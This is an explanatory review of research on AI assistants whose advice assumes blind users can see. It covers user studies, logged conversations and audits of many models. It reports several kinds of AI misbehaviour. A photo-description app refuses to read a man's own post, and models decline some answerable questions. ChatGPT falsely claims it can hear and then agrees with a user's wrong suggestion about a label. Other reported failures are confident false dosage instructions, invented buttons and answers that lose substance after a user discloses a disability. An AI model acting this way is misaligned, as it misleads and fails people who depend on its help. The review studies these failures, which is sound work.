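# Why AI advice assumes a sighted user, and whether disability-aware sources correct it

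## What does it mean for an AI's advice to assume that the user can see?

People now ask general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, the practical questions they used to put to a search engine or a relative. A cook making a sauce might ask how to tell when the butter is ready, and the assistant may well reply, "Check if the butter looks golden brown." This advice assumes that the cook can see the butter, so a blind cook can't act on it.

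*Vid2Coach* (Huh, Ashutosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the butter reply as an example of what general-purpose AI suggests to blind and low-vision (BLV) people. The advice is flawed because it assumes sight, meaning that it works only if the user can see and the assistant gives it without checking whether they can.

A cook can brown butter without seeing it. Butter contains some water, and while that water boils off, the pan sizzles and the temperature stays near the boiling point of water. Then the sizzling dies down, the temperature climbs and the butter starts to smell nutty. The cook can hear and smell these changes, and a talking thermometer can read the temperature aloud. Huh and colleagues watched three vision rehabilitation therapists, who teach everyday tasks to blind and low-vision people, adapt cooking videos for blind cooks. Where the narration in a video might mention that the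 butter had started to melt, one therapist told her student to feel it soften under the spatula or listen for sizzling. Methods like these, which rely on touch, sound, smell or an adapted tool, are called non-visual techniques.

### Three forms of the fault

Huh and colleagues describe three ways general-purpose AI fails blind and low-vision users: it relies on visual cues, refers them to a sighted person, or gives advice too generic to use.

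The butter reply relies on a visual cue, and so does some advice about using a computer. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of blind users' experience with AI tools and accessibility forums, reproduces an exchange in which a user asked ChatGPT how to share an Excel document. The instructions included "click the green button", although the user had said they were blind. Colour is a poor way to identify a button for someone whose software reads out its label. On the forums, human contributors often gave the exact keystrokes or the path through the menus.

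Referral to a sighted person would mean, in the butter case, telling the cook to have somebody with sight watch the pan. This reply does take the user's blindness into account. What it assumes is that the job needs eyes, so someone else must supply them. It would be too quick to call every referral a fault, though. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people for *Misfitting With AI*, a study of how they check the output of apps that describe images, and some of them deliberately turned to trusted sighted people when accuracy mattered. The trouble starts when a referral takes the place of a technique that would have worked. One therapist in the *Vid2Coach* study asked her student to judge the food for herself, reasoning that a remote sighted helper or an internet connection might not be there next time. (The student said afterwards that she would have liked more visual confirmation,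 so even between a good teacher and a willing learner this isn't settled.)

Huh and colleagues give a reminder to be careful while cooking as an example of generic advice. Such a warning doesn't by itself help the cook do the task. Therapists give these warnings too. One of them told her student to be careful taking cookies out of the oven and not to forget the mitts. But the three therapists also made an average of 15 edits per recipe to add tips and workarounds, such as cracking an egg into a separate bowl first so that the cook can feel for bits of shell.

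Vague advice also assumes sight, because it leaves out steps that a sighted user can fill in by looking but a blind user needs spelled out. Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* complained of superficial, underspecified answers as well as visual ones, and the study notes that a sighted user can often infer what such an answer means from the layout of the screen.

Huh and colleagues list these forms to explain a design choice and don't say how often each occurs, so the list is more useful as a set of terms than as evidence. They add that referrals and generic tips appear even when someone has prompted the model for accessible advice. If so, a model could drop every colour word and still be of no use to a blind cook, and a test that only searched for words like "look" and "green" would miss the failure.

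### Insults and wrong descriptions are different problems

Blind people have other complaints about AI, and two of them are easy to confuse with this one.

The first is the way assistants talk about disability. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind users of generative AI. Three had asked ChatGPT or Copilot for information related to blindness and received condolences along the lines of "I'm sorry, you're blind". Two others asked ChatGPT for a story about a blind traveller and got a hero who was "courageous" and "resilient", which one of them found stereotypical. These replies grate, but a reply that opens with pity can still give a technique that works. The butter reply is polite, so a check for offensive language would pass it.

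The other complaint is that AI sometimes describes images incorrectly. Many BLV people use it to read labels or to find out what is in a photograph. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a report from the American Foundation for the Blind, quotes a person who used AI to read the directions on a tube of topical medication. The AI told them to chew four tablets twice a day. In the report's survey, 21% of BLV users of such tools said that a mistake had hurt them. A more accurate model would make fewer of these false statements, but it would still say that butter is ready when it is "golden brown", because that is true.

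When an assistant watches through a camera and talks as the user moves about, an error of description becomes partly an assumption of sight, because the assistant behaves as if the user would see the mistake. In *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) coined the term "sighted-default bias" for this problem. They list three signs: long-winded descriptions, delays that assume the user can safely stop and wait, and overconfident claims that assume the user can check by looking. Their list differs from that of Huh and colleagues, mainly because it comes from a study of live descriptions of a person's surroundings, whereas the butter reply is an instruction for doing a task, but the underlying mistake looks much the same.

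### Sight, screen readers and prompts

"Blind and low-vision" covers people with no sight, people who can tell light from dark, and people with low vision, who have some useful sight that glasses cannot fully correct. Of the 15 people Zhao and colleagues interviewed at the start of their project, five were fully blind, five had light perception, four had low vision and one had lost central vision. One of those with low vision used a magnifier and listed no screen reader.

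A visual cue that is useless to one blind or low-vision person can help another. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) describes a participant with limited usable vision who was looking for the entrance of a building. ChatGPT pointed her to some glass doors. She replied that she couldn't necessarily see them and asked for another landmark, and ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area. She got there by following the light and listening for people coming in. Removing all visual language from the answer would have removed the hint that worked, so it is better to find out what the person can perceive.

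Many BLV people read an assistant's answers with a screen reader, software such as JAWS, NVDA or VoiceOver that speaks what is on the screen or sends it to a braille display. Users usually control it by keyboard or touch gestures. A sighted reader can glance at a page and jump to the useful part, but a screen reader presents one item at a time, and its user can skip ahead only where the page has headings or other markers. When Adnin and Das did their interviews in early 2024, ChatGPT and Claude lacked proper headings, and participants had to use the arrow keys to go through a whole conversation to find the newest reply. The interfaces may have improved since, but screen readers still present text in sequence, so longer answers take longer to hear. If an answer buries one usable technique under six visual ones, a blind user has to listen to all seven. The therapists in the *Vid2Coach* study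 seem to have had this in mind when they cut chatter from the recipes and broke long sentences into single actions.

What a model writes also depends on the text it receives. A prompt is the message a user sends. A system prompt contains standing instructions, normally from the company or developer running the assistant, that the model receives before the conversation starts. It could ask for non-visual techniques in every answer. In retrieval grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, software searches a chosen collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. The *Vid2Coach* system, from the paper of the same name by Huh and colleagues, does this with videos and guides on non-visual cooking.

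### Misfitting

Huh and colleagues say that suggestions like the butter one make BLV users "feel misfit". The word comes from disability studies, where Rosemarie Garland-Thomson developed the idea in *Misfits*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2020. The article uses the image of a square peg in a round hole. The problem lies in trying to put one into the other, not in the peg or the hole.

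Alharbi and colleagues retell Garland-Thomson's example of a wheelchair user, who may fit in a building that has elevators and misfit in one that has only stairs, though the person's body is the same in both. The example builds on the social model of disability, which locates disability more in the barriers that a society puts up than in anyone's body. Garland-Thomson focuses more closely on how a particular body fits a particular place.

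Alharbi and colleagues apply the idea to apps that describe what a phone's camera captures. The models behind these apps learned largely from pictures taken by sighted people, and they are less accurate on pictures taken by blind people. Developers responded by adding spoken guidance for aiming the camera. Microsoft's Seeing AI app, for example, announces which edges of a document are in view. Participants found this frustrating too, because they still had to work out which way to move and how far. The guidance created a new misfit, perhaps because it followed a sighted person's idea of how to aim. Something similar may happen when a model is asked for accessible advice and tells the cook to fetch someone who can see.

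Alharbi and colleagues were writing about photographs, but the idea applies fairly easily to advice. The same sentence about butter fits a sighted cook and misfits a blind one, and checking whether it is correct won't reveal the difference. Garland-Thomson argues that people who keep running into barriers become expert at getting round them. If she is right, blind cooks already have the knowledge missing from the butter reply, and help might come from them. Alharbi and colleagues add that the aim should not be to make people fit the technology, and that it is fair to ask why blind users should have to do the extra work of checking and correcting it at all.

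### How many blind people use AI

The best recent figures for the United States come from a survey that the American Foundation for the Blind ran between July and October 2025. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,735 adults, of whom 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 368 were blind or had low vision. Everyone surveyed already used AI at least occasionally, so the results show what blind and low-vision users do with AI but not what share of all blind and low-vision Americans use it. The full sample was also unusually well educated, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree, and 84% had jobs.

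Within those limits, BLV respondents were heavy users. Hanuschock and Silverman analysed the people who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, including 458 disabled people, 290 of them BLV. These counts cover only that use, not all disabled AI users. The 290 make up 79% of the BLV respondents, and 51% of them used such descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users.

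Other answers are more relevant to the butter question. Silverman and colleagues found that among people who used AI for writing and note-taking, mostly through ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly, 55% of blind and low-vision (BLV) users called it extremely helpful, compared with 47% of sighted users. Among users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, 87% of BLV people and 74% of sighted people used them for quick web searches.

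None of these figures measures how many people ask an AI how to do something. The only evidence on this comes from interviews, which show that it happens but not how often. Of the 19 people Adnin and Das interviewed, one had asked for tactile activities for her blind daughter's birthday party, another had used AI to put together a weight-loss programme, and a third had wanted suggestions on raising a child as a blind parent.

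## What happens when blind people ask general-purpose assistants for help?

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention. Researchers need to watch blind people use an assistant to complete a task, or at least keep a record of the conversation, to find out what the assistant does.

For *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Ruei-Che Chang and four colleagues at the University of Michigan watched eight people use ChatGPT's live video mode. The feature, which OpenAI released in December 2024, lets a user point a phone camera at something and talk about it with the assistant. Six participants were blind and two had low vision, and their ages ranged from 18 to the early seventies.

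The researchers prepared nine everyday scenarios for two-hour sessions. Four involved objects: finding out what was on a souvenir cup, telling two spice bottles apart, sorting four spray bottles by brand and scent, and picking out the chocolate with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories. The other five involved places. Participants looked for an umbrella in a room, the stairs or the lift, and a sheltered bench outdoors. They also used ChatGPT to learn what a building's interior looked like, so they could discuss it with sighted friends, and to work out how to tell a rideshare driver where they were. Two researchers went along to keep them safe and to help when ChatGPT couldn't.

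### Requests to look

ChatGPT kept asking these people to use their eyes. When one woman wanted the details on a bottle, it asked whether she could read them off the label. It asked another woman, trying to find an entrance, whether there were any signs or doors in front of her. It asked a third, looking for the umbrella, whether she saw a closet, and she concluded, "This was trained for sighted people but not blind people." Six of the eight participants found such requests confusing or frustrating.

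It also referred people to others, telling a participant who has some sight in one eye that she might have to check a sign or ask someone nearby. She said that a blind person could feel dismissed by this, and that people are afraid of letting others know they can't see. Counting completed tasks would not capture this harm.

When the camera doesn't show what a blind user asks about, an assistant may respond as if the user can look for themselves. In one exchange, a woman blind from birth asked ChatGPT for the ingredients on two bottles of seasoning, but the sides facing the camera didn't list them. ChatGPT listed what such seasonings usually contain and suggested that she check the label. When she asked it to check for her, it agreed, but then repeated the usual ingredients and asked whether she could read them. The camera's limited view was part of the problem, but ChatGPT could have asked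 her to turn the bottle round, which she could have done without seeing it.

ChatGPT was capable of this kind of help. Another participant held up a chocolate bar and asked for the label, and ChatGPT asked him to angle it to reduce the glare. He wasn't sure how. It told him to tilt the bar a little away from the light, confirmed that this was better and read the label out. (He was blind from birth but could perceive light, which may have made the instruction easier to follow. Someone with no light perception might have needed to hear which edge to tip, and which way.)

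ChatGPT also correctly told a young man with low vision, who was holding up three chocolate bars, that the one on the left had the most cocoa. It suggested that one woman look for the umbrella under the table or in a bag or drawer, all places she could search by hand, and she liked the ideas. But it told another participant to look inside a bed in a room that had no bed. Overall, Chang and colleagues found ChatGPT useful when the object was still and in plain view.

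ChatGPT was much less useful when something moved. One man asked it to tell him when it could read the main label on a bottle he was going to rotate. It agreed, but said nothing while he turned the bottle all the way round. Another participant asked eighteen times whether it could see the umbrella. Someone Zhao and colleagues interviewed in China asked the AI to say when it recognised a door, and also heard nothing. A sighted user would hardly notice this problem, because they would see the label come round. Even the app's warning against using it for live navigation worked only for sighted users, because it appeared briefly on the screen and screen reader users couldn't access it.

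Chang and colleagues recorded the sessions and print many of the exchanges, so there is little doubt that some replies assumed sight. They didn't count these replies, so the study doesn't show how common they were. The "six of eight" figure is the number of people they bothered. The researchers also designed the scenarios themselves to cover a range of difficulty, and nobody knows how closely that range matches what blind people ask on an ordinary day.

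### Telling the assistant

Several participants told ChatGPT that they couldn't see. One man had learned from an earlier app to explain his situation at the start, so he said that he was blind and was looking for an umbrella in an unfamiliar room. The descriptions he got were no more useful than before. Others said that they were blind, that they couldn't see the stairs, or that they had a cane with them. ChatGPT sometimes adapted, but it usually kept suggesting things that only a sighted person could do.

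The blind man with the chocolate bar held the souvenir cup and told ChatGPT that he was trying to describe it in non-visual language for a blind person who had never seen. ChatGPT treated this as a writing exercise and asked him what colour or pattern the cup had. When he explained that he meant the image from the camera, it asked whether he could feel any differences in texture, then asked about the handle, shape and weight. The questions had moved from sight to touch, but ChatGPT was still asking him for the description he wanted from it.

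Later he said that he was blind and asked what he could mention to his driver. ChatGPT replied that it could hear the sound and that he was near a building with an interesting canopy, and suggested mentioning any pillars or columns around him. When he questioned this, it said that it couldn't process sound.

These are a handful of conversations with one product. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) measured the same failure in a different setting. They interviewed 15 blind people about household products they had recently assembled, learned to use or tried to fix, then watched seven other blind people do such tasks with the help of AI. They excluded anyone with enough sight to use a magnifier. In June and July 2025, the seven worked with the manufacturers' manuals and their usual AI tools. They most often used Be My AI, an app for blind people that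 then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Some also used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Seeing AI.

Be My AI is an app made for blind people that uses a general-purpose model, so it isn't strictly a general-purpose assistant. Even when participants explicitly asked for cues they could feel, roughly 80% of the replies from these tools relied on colours, printed labels or figures in the manual.

Skilful prompting didn't prevent answers that relied on sight. A woman who rated herself an expert told ChatGPT that she was blind and asked how to set a lamp timer to 7 p.m. She asked for positions on a clock face, with no colours and no "you should see". ChatGPT replied that 7PM was marked on the dark side of the dial, and that the time would be right when the pointer looked aligned with it. When another expert asked how to tell whether she had fitted a phone holder correctly, the answer was to tighten it "until it looks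 straight".

The 80% figure comes from seven people and four products. The manuals were also full of diagrams and lettered parts, so a model that followed them closely would have given visual instructions anyway. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of all AI advice assumes sight, or even how much of the advice given to people who say they are blind does.

### What it costs

The four products were a desk organiser with 15 parts, a ring light with five, a lamp timer and an alarm clock. Participants had to set the timer and the clock, then find and fix a fault the experimenter introduced afterwards, such as a partly disconnected power supply on the clock. Participants couldn't use videos or call a volunteer. They could ask the experimenter for help, but this counted against them. The time limits were roughly four times what six sighted members of the research team had needed with the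 manual alone.

| Product | Sighted average | Time allowed | Average share of steps done correctly without help | Finished without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring light | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 48% | 1 of 7 |
| Desk organiser (first two steps of the manual) | 9 minutes | 32 minutes | 11% | 0 of 7 |
| Lamp timer | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 11% setting it, 0% fixing it | 0 of 7 |
| Alarm clock | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 0% setting it, 0% fixing it | 0 of 7 |

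The only success was by a former carpenter, who assembled the ring light in ten minutes. Padma Reddy and colleagues report an overall completion rate of 2.4%, which fits one success in 42 attempts if setting a device and fixing it count separately. Their introduction says that nobody completed a task independently, but the detailed results include the carpenter. Every step after a participant's first error counted as wrong, so a zero means only that nobody got past the first step unaided.

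Participants had other problems besides visual instructions. The researchers found that 64% of the AI replies contained something false, such as a locking mechanism that didn't exist. Participants also lost time retaking photographs that were blurred or cut off, and pop-up advertisements kept taking them away from the web page with the ring light's manual. They spent 20% to 30% of the time asking the AI again for something they could use. That is probably the best estimate of the time they lost directly to the assumption of sight, though some of those repeat questions must have had other causes.

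The study had no group of blind people doing the same tasks from good non-visual instructions, which would have helped separate the causes. The closest equivalent was the help the experimenter gave on request, which followed a pattern the researchers had drawn from their earlier interviews: what each part feels like, how to hold it, what to do with it, and how to check the result by hand. For the desk organiser, the experimenter described two large wooden panels with handle cut-outs at the top, and told participants to stand them up with the smooth faces outwards and the grooves facing each other. After sliding in a mesh shelf, participants were to feel whether it sloped, which would mean it sat in grooves of different heights.

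With instructions like these, participants asked for clarification almost 80% less often than they had with the AI. The wording can't explain all of that drop, because the experimenter also had the product on the table and knew how it went together. But the ring light results also suggest that wording matters. Participants using the same AI tools did far better with the ring light than with the desk organiser. Its manual gave one action per step and relied little on diagrams, and its parts were easy to tell apart by touch, though it also had only a third as many parts.

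The 15 people interviewed estimated that they managed such jobs without another person's help about 10% of the time. They also described problems that timing the jobs wouldn't reveal. One had repeatedly felt a device for a button that the AI had made up. "You start doubting yourself instead of the instructions," she said. Be My AI told another to turn a temperature dial but not which way or how far, so he had to guess, although the manual apparently had arrows showing this.

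### Errors of seeing and errors about the user

An AI is no help to a blind person when it invents a button or tells them to look at the dark side of a dial. The invented button is a mistake about the object, while the instruction about the dial may be accurate but wrongly assumes the person can see. The largest record of blind people's conversations with a model in daily life shows why it helps to distinguish these errors.

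For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues built an app called VisionPal and asked 20 blind and low-vision people to use it for two weeks in late 2024. Users took a photograph, got a one-sentence description from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could then ask questions about it. They used the app for their own purposes, such as checking on a guide dog while running on a treadmill or keeping track of boxes while preparing to move house.

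Of the first descriptions, 91.8% contained nothing false, but the answers to follow-up questions were less accurate. Participants asked 549 follow-up questions that were answerable from the photograph. GPT-4o answered 56.6% of them fully and correctly, and another 6.4% correctly but incompletely. Its answers to 22.2% were partly or wholly false, and it declined to answer 10.8%. In the remaining 4%, the model ignored the question or a technical fault occurred.

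Most of the false answers were visual errors. GPT-4o misread an airline seat number, which caused confusion during boarding, and it reported no blue mould on a piece of cheese when the user's friend could see some. Questions about text had the highest error rate, with false information in 34.6% of answers, including wrong cooking times and wrong doses of medicine. Participants still rated their trust in the app at an average of 3.76 out of 5. A wrong dose sounds as plausible as the right one, and participants couldn't check it by looking at the packet.

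Blind users also can't safely check an answer by asking the assistant again. In the study by Chang and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly identified two spray bottles a participant was holding as ruby grapefruit. She asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus. It replied that if the label said peppermint citrus, then that was what it was, which left her to check a label she couldn't read. A moment later, it wrongly claimed that the label did say peppermint citrus.

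None of the percentages from VisionPal measures how often the model assumed sight. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues scored the answers for truth and completeness, not for whether a blind person could act on them, so an answer could count as correct and still be useless to the person who asked. The app's opening instruction also asked GPT-4o for information useful to a blind or low-vision person, so the results come from a model whose prompt already gave a strong hint about the user.

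Even so, the diaries and interviews describe many cases where the app misjudged what the user needed. One woman said that getting all the information was "like pulling teeth". She also objected when the app called a scene "warm", because she wanted the facts and would decide for herself how to feel. Others wanted the app to tell them that a receipt was upside down and how to retake the picture. The app read out one man's letter, including salary details, but refused to read the details on another man's post. Such refusals are meant to protect privacy, but someone who can't read his own post may then have to show it to a neighbour.

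An assistant can also tailor its answer to a blind user but describe the object incorrectly. One man who was setting up his printer asked GPT-4o to explain to a blind person how to change the black ink cartridge, and its detailed answer included braille markings the printer didn't have. In the study by Padma Reddy and colleagues, one participant had lost patience with hearing about parts A and B. Be My AI acknowledged his frustration and described part A well by touch, as a large, thick, flat panel with an oval hole he could put his fingers through. But it then told him that part B was a screw, when it was actually a mesh panel.

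Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's "captioning skill", at which GPT-4o did well, from what they call the "visual assistant" skill. They break the second into nine behaviours. The assistant should ask what the person is trying to do, agree on how much detail they want, and learn what they can perceive and what situation they are in. It should also use neutral language, attempt an answer with caveats instead of leaving things out, admit uncertainty, explain how to improve the picture in terms a blind person can use, warn about private information in view, and refer the user elsewhere when a task is beyond its abilities.

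This is a proposal based on the diaries, the interviews and earlier research. The study didn't include an assistant that behaved this way, so it doesn't show how much the nine behaviours would help. They are also easy to get wrong. One of the sample replies identifies a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the nutritional label for allergens, which the user may not be able to read. A better sample reply says that the user's fruit is probably ripe and suggests checking its softness and smell.

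### Assistants in 2026

All the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little newer evidence. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) follows one blind woman, Laura, who asked ChatGPT to help her find a stain on a blanket through her phone's camera. When ChatGPT failed, she called a sighted volunteer through the Be My Eyes app. The volunteer helped her inspect the blanket in several ways, none of which had occurred in her exchange with ChatGPT.

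In a larger test in July 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (*Touvigation*, 2026) asked 12 blind adults to find a thermos cup in two unfamiliar rooms, with four minutes for each attempt. In some attempts they had help from Doubao, a general-purpose assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance that all of them already used. They found the cup in 28 of 48 attempts with Doubao and in 41 of 48 without any AI.

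The comparison isn't quite fair to Doubao, because participants got a rough hint about where the cup was, such as "on a table", only in the attempts without AI. They also blamed their difficulties on several things, including slow replies, wrong directions and their own missteps. The assumption of sight shows up more clearly in separate interviews with eight blind and low-vision people about Doubao and similar tools. The interviewees complained that directions such as "1–2 meters away" and "slightly to the left front" meant little to them as they walked, and that the tools often left out what an object was made of or how it felt. They wanted distances in steps or arm's lengths.

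Wang and colleagues built a system that gives directions of this kind, and participants using it found the cup in all 48 attempts. The system also tracks the room with a depth sensor, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the wording. Some of the wording clearly helped, though. One man, told that the cup was about eight inches tall, held his hand at that height and swept it across the surface without knocking down the shorter objects.

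Zhao and colleagues compared Doubao with their own assistant, which they built on a Doubao model to give brief replies that keep to the user's goal. Nine blind and low-vision people succeeded about as often with either assistant, but averaged 92 seconds with the new one and 117 with Doubao. The 25-second difference is similarly hard to interpret, because the new assistant also had a different live connection, which may account for some of it.

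Many of the people who did so poorly with Doubao in the search for the cup said that they still turned to it whenever they needed something seen, and that they valued its descriptions even when these didn't lead them to the cup.

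## How common is the problem when many models are tested?

Watching seven or eight people use one or two products shows what the problem looks like, but not how common it is across models. Researchers measure that with audits, asking many models the same set of questions and scoring the answers.

Some audits check whether an answer takes disabled people into account. The butter reply would do badly on such a test because it leaves out cooks who can't see the pan. Other audits check whether answers get worse when a user mentions a disability. They would detect a model that explains a subject properly to most people but vaguely to someone who says they are blind.

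The audits below measured related faults, so their percentages are not the rate at which AI advice assumes sight. None of the audits asked models how to do everyday tasks and then counted the answers that need sight.

### Do answers mention blind people?

In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) put 35 questions to 17 models. Four of the models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and two from Cohere. The other 13 came from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, whose models anyone can download and run.

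GPT-4.1 generated 50 questions, and two people removed 15 that were too narrow, repetitive or personal. One of the remaining 35 was "How can workplaces become more accessible and welcoming to people with disabilities?"

Unlike an ordinary request for advice, that question already asks about disabled people, as do the others, and Dash and colleagues deliberately excluded first-person questions. A model whose cooking advice never accounts for blind cooks could still mention screen readers when someone asks about accessible workplaces. So the results probably overstate how often blindness comes up in everyday advice.

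The scoring used nine categories: vision, hearing, speech, mobility, neurological disorders, genetic and developmental disorders, learning disorders, sensory and cognitive disorders (including here autism and ADHD), and mental health. For each category, GPT-4.1 picked out any part of the answer that applied and scored its depth. An answer got 0 for no mention, 1 for a bare mention, 2 for one concrete example, and 3 for several details.

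Suppose a model answers the workplace question by recommending that offices put in ramps and adjustable desks, caption their video meetings, buy software that works with screen readers, and remember that some staff have anxiety. This covers mobility, hearing, vision and mental health, so the answer's coverage score is 4 out of 9, or 0.44. Vision gets a depth of 2, because screen readers are one concrete example. Adding braille signs and high-contrast displays would raise the depth to 3 but would not change coverage. Anxiety gets a 1, because the answer includes no measures to address it. Each disability also has its own coverage score, the share of the 35 answers that mention it. If 21 mention mobility, mobility scores 0.60.

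The average answer covered between 3.9 and 5.7 of the nine categories, with the lowest score from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and the highest from GPT-4.1. Vision was mentioned more often than any other disability. It appeared in 74% to 94% of answers, depending on the model, and the average across the 17 models was 84%. The averages were 24% for speech and 26% for genetic and developmental disorders.

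The paper's tables contain some errors that could affect this gap. Three tables of lower depth scores have captions that say they show a depth of 3, and the coverage and depth tables disagree by a few questions in places. But GPT-4.1's four depth shares for vision add up to 100%, as they should if only the captions are wrong, and its nine disability scores average to its published overall score of 0.638. The gap is also too big for a few questions to explain. Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it is narrowest, 26 answers mentioned vision and 15 mentioned genetic and developmental disorders. Blind people are not the group these models leave out most when the subject is accessibility.

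An answer that mentions vision may still not be very useful. GPT-4.1 brought up vision in 32 of its 35 answers, but 15 of these were bare mentions. Five gave one concrete example and twelve gave several details, which was the best result of any model. Even then, an answer can get a top score just by listing equipment. The rubric's example of a deep answer is a single sentence that lists screen readers, braille devices, tactile maps and high-contrast displays without explaining any of them, so it wouldn't help a blind person with a task like browning butter.

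Dash and colleagues also cut answers off at 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. A model that covered the disabilities one by one, starting with the most familiar, might have reached the limit before it got to speech. This could explain some of vision's lead.

### Do answers get worse when the question mentions blindness?

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compares answers to pairs of questions. One question in each pair is neutral, such as "How can parents support children's education at home?" The other is the same question about "children with vision impairments". Each of the 234 neutral questions has nine disability-aware versions, one for each disability category used by Dash and colleagues, for a total of 2,106. The questions cover education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology.

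The 21 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and many smaller models that anyone can download. Panda and colleagues scored every answer in three ways. A program called VADER rated how positive the answer sounded by looking up its words in a list. A measure called Regard classified whether the answer showed people in a positive, neutral or negative light. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the answer out of 10 for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

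They then counted the pairs in which the disability-aware answer scored at least 5% lower than the neutral one. For example, if the judge gave the neutral answer an 8, the disability-aware answer counted as worse at 7.6 or below.

For vision, the judge marked the answer down in 37% of pairs. The table shows this next to the coverage figures from Dash and colleagues, averaged over their 17 models. Both sets of results are from 2025.

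| Disability | Answers that mentioned it: Dash and colleagues | Pairs in which the judge marked the disability-aware answer down: Panda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 84% | 37% |
| Mobility | 81% | 42% |
| Hearing | 74% | 42% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 56% | 36% |
| Learning | 55% | 37% |
| Neurological | 51% | 43% |
| Mental health | 43% | 37% |
| Genetic and developmental | 26% | 41% |
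| Speech | 24% | 48% |

Speech scores worst on both measures and vision scores comparatively well on both, but the two measures are otherwise only loosely related. For example, the models' answers mention mobility nearly as often as vision but lose more marks on it.

Results varied much more between models than between disabilities. On vision, the share of answers marked down ranged from 14% for Phi-3.5-mini to 65% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 26% and GPT-4o at 45%. The measure compares each model only with itself, and a model whose ordinary answers are mediocre has less room to be marked down. Phi-3.5-mini's low share therefore doesn't mean it gives blind people the best advice.

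Panda and colleagues also describe errors in answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models. Some answers confused one disability with another. When asked how film festivals could include filmmakers with vision impairments, the model suggested captions and sign-language interpreters, which people have to see. Other answers offered visually impaired people accommodations for physical disabilities, such as wheelchair access, or left out basic tools such as screen readers. Suggesting captions comes close to assuming the user can see, although the error seems to come from treating "disability" as a single category.

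The results for tone are less alarming than they look. For vision, the disability-aware answer sounded less positive in 52% of pairs and portrayed people more negatively in 61%, but these figures leave out how often it scored higher. If tone varied at random, the disability-aware answer would still score lower in nearly half the pairs, so 52% means little by itself. A separate comparison of averages for Llama-3.1-8B showed a real fall in tone when questions mentioned vision. Part of that fall may come from vocabulary, because an answer about blindness is likely to need words such as "loss" and "difficulty", which a word list counts as negative.

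The results also depend very much on the 5% cut-off. Panda and colleagues tested this by applying several cut-offs to the judge's marks for Llama-3.1-8B's answers on all nine disabilities. The share of answers that counted as worse was 85% with a 1% cut-off, 58% with 5%, 30% with 10%, and 12% with 20%. (Their main results give the same model 45% at the 5% cut-off, and they don't explain the difference.) Llama-3.1-8B's answers about vision still averaged about 7.9 out of 10 in each of the six domains, so by the judge's standard a typical answer was decent and a smaller number were bad.

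### Are the paired questions equally hard?

A drop in scores is evidence of bias only if the two questions were equally hard to answer well, and in many of these pairs they weren't. "What should I know before going on a cruise?" has dozens of acceptable answers. The version for a traveller with a mobility impairment needs most of the same advice, plus accurate knowledge of ships, ports and cabins that a model has probably read much less about. A human travel agent might also do worse on it.

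The marking was also stricter for disability-aware questions. For a neutral question, the judge had to check whether the advice was specific and technically correct. For a disability-aware question, it also had to check whether the advice included "disability-specific accommodations" and whether any recommendations didn't fit the disability.

Panda and colleagues compared pairs because some questions are harder than others. Pairing deals with this when both questions are equally hard, but here mentioning the disability makes one of them harder. So the 37% combines at least three things: worse treatment of a subject because it involves blindness, the added difficulty of the question, and stricter marking. Nobody can separate these using the published scores.

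A poor answer to a hard question still fails the blind person who asked it, but the difficulty changes the likely remedy. If models do worse because they lack specialised knowledge, better sources should help. If they can provide the information but leave it out of answers to disabled people, more sources may not help.

Many of the disability-aware questions don't come from a disabled person, either. The one about schooling comes from a parent, and others come from professionals or event organisers. AccessEval therefore measures how well models handle disability as a topic more than how they treat a blind user. The neutral answers might have shown how often ordinary advice assumes sight, but the judge marked them as general advice and had no instruction to look for this assumption, so an answer full of visual cues could have scored 9.

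### Asking the same question twice

In a newer audit, *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (November 2026), Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal questions by asking models the same questions with and without a disclosure. They used 26 disclosures and 500 academic and professional questions in ten subjects. Ten disclosures are short statements such as "I have visual impairment." The other 16 are earlier messages in the same conversation, such as a request for help with the screen reader JAWS. Five open-weight models answered every combination, giving 65,000 pairs of answers.

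In one pair, the user asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which banks use to price financial options. When the user didn't disclose using a screen reader, the model derived the equation line by line. When the user had first asked how JAWS, a screen reader, reads out blocks of code, the model gave no equations. It compared an option to an insurance policy and offered to go into the mathematics. Screen readers can read properly formatted equations, so leaving them out didn't make the answer more accessible.

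Upadhyay and colleagues built a score for this kind of loss, from 0 (nothing lost) to 1. It combines how much notation disappeared, how many rigorous sentences still had a close match, and how much technical vocabulary and explicit reasoning remained. The score averaged 0.34 across all 26 disclosures. Physics and mathematics lost the most and medicine the least.

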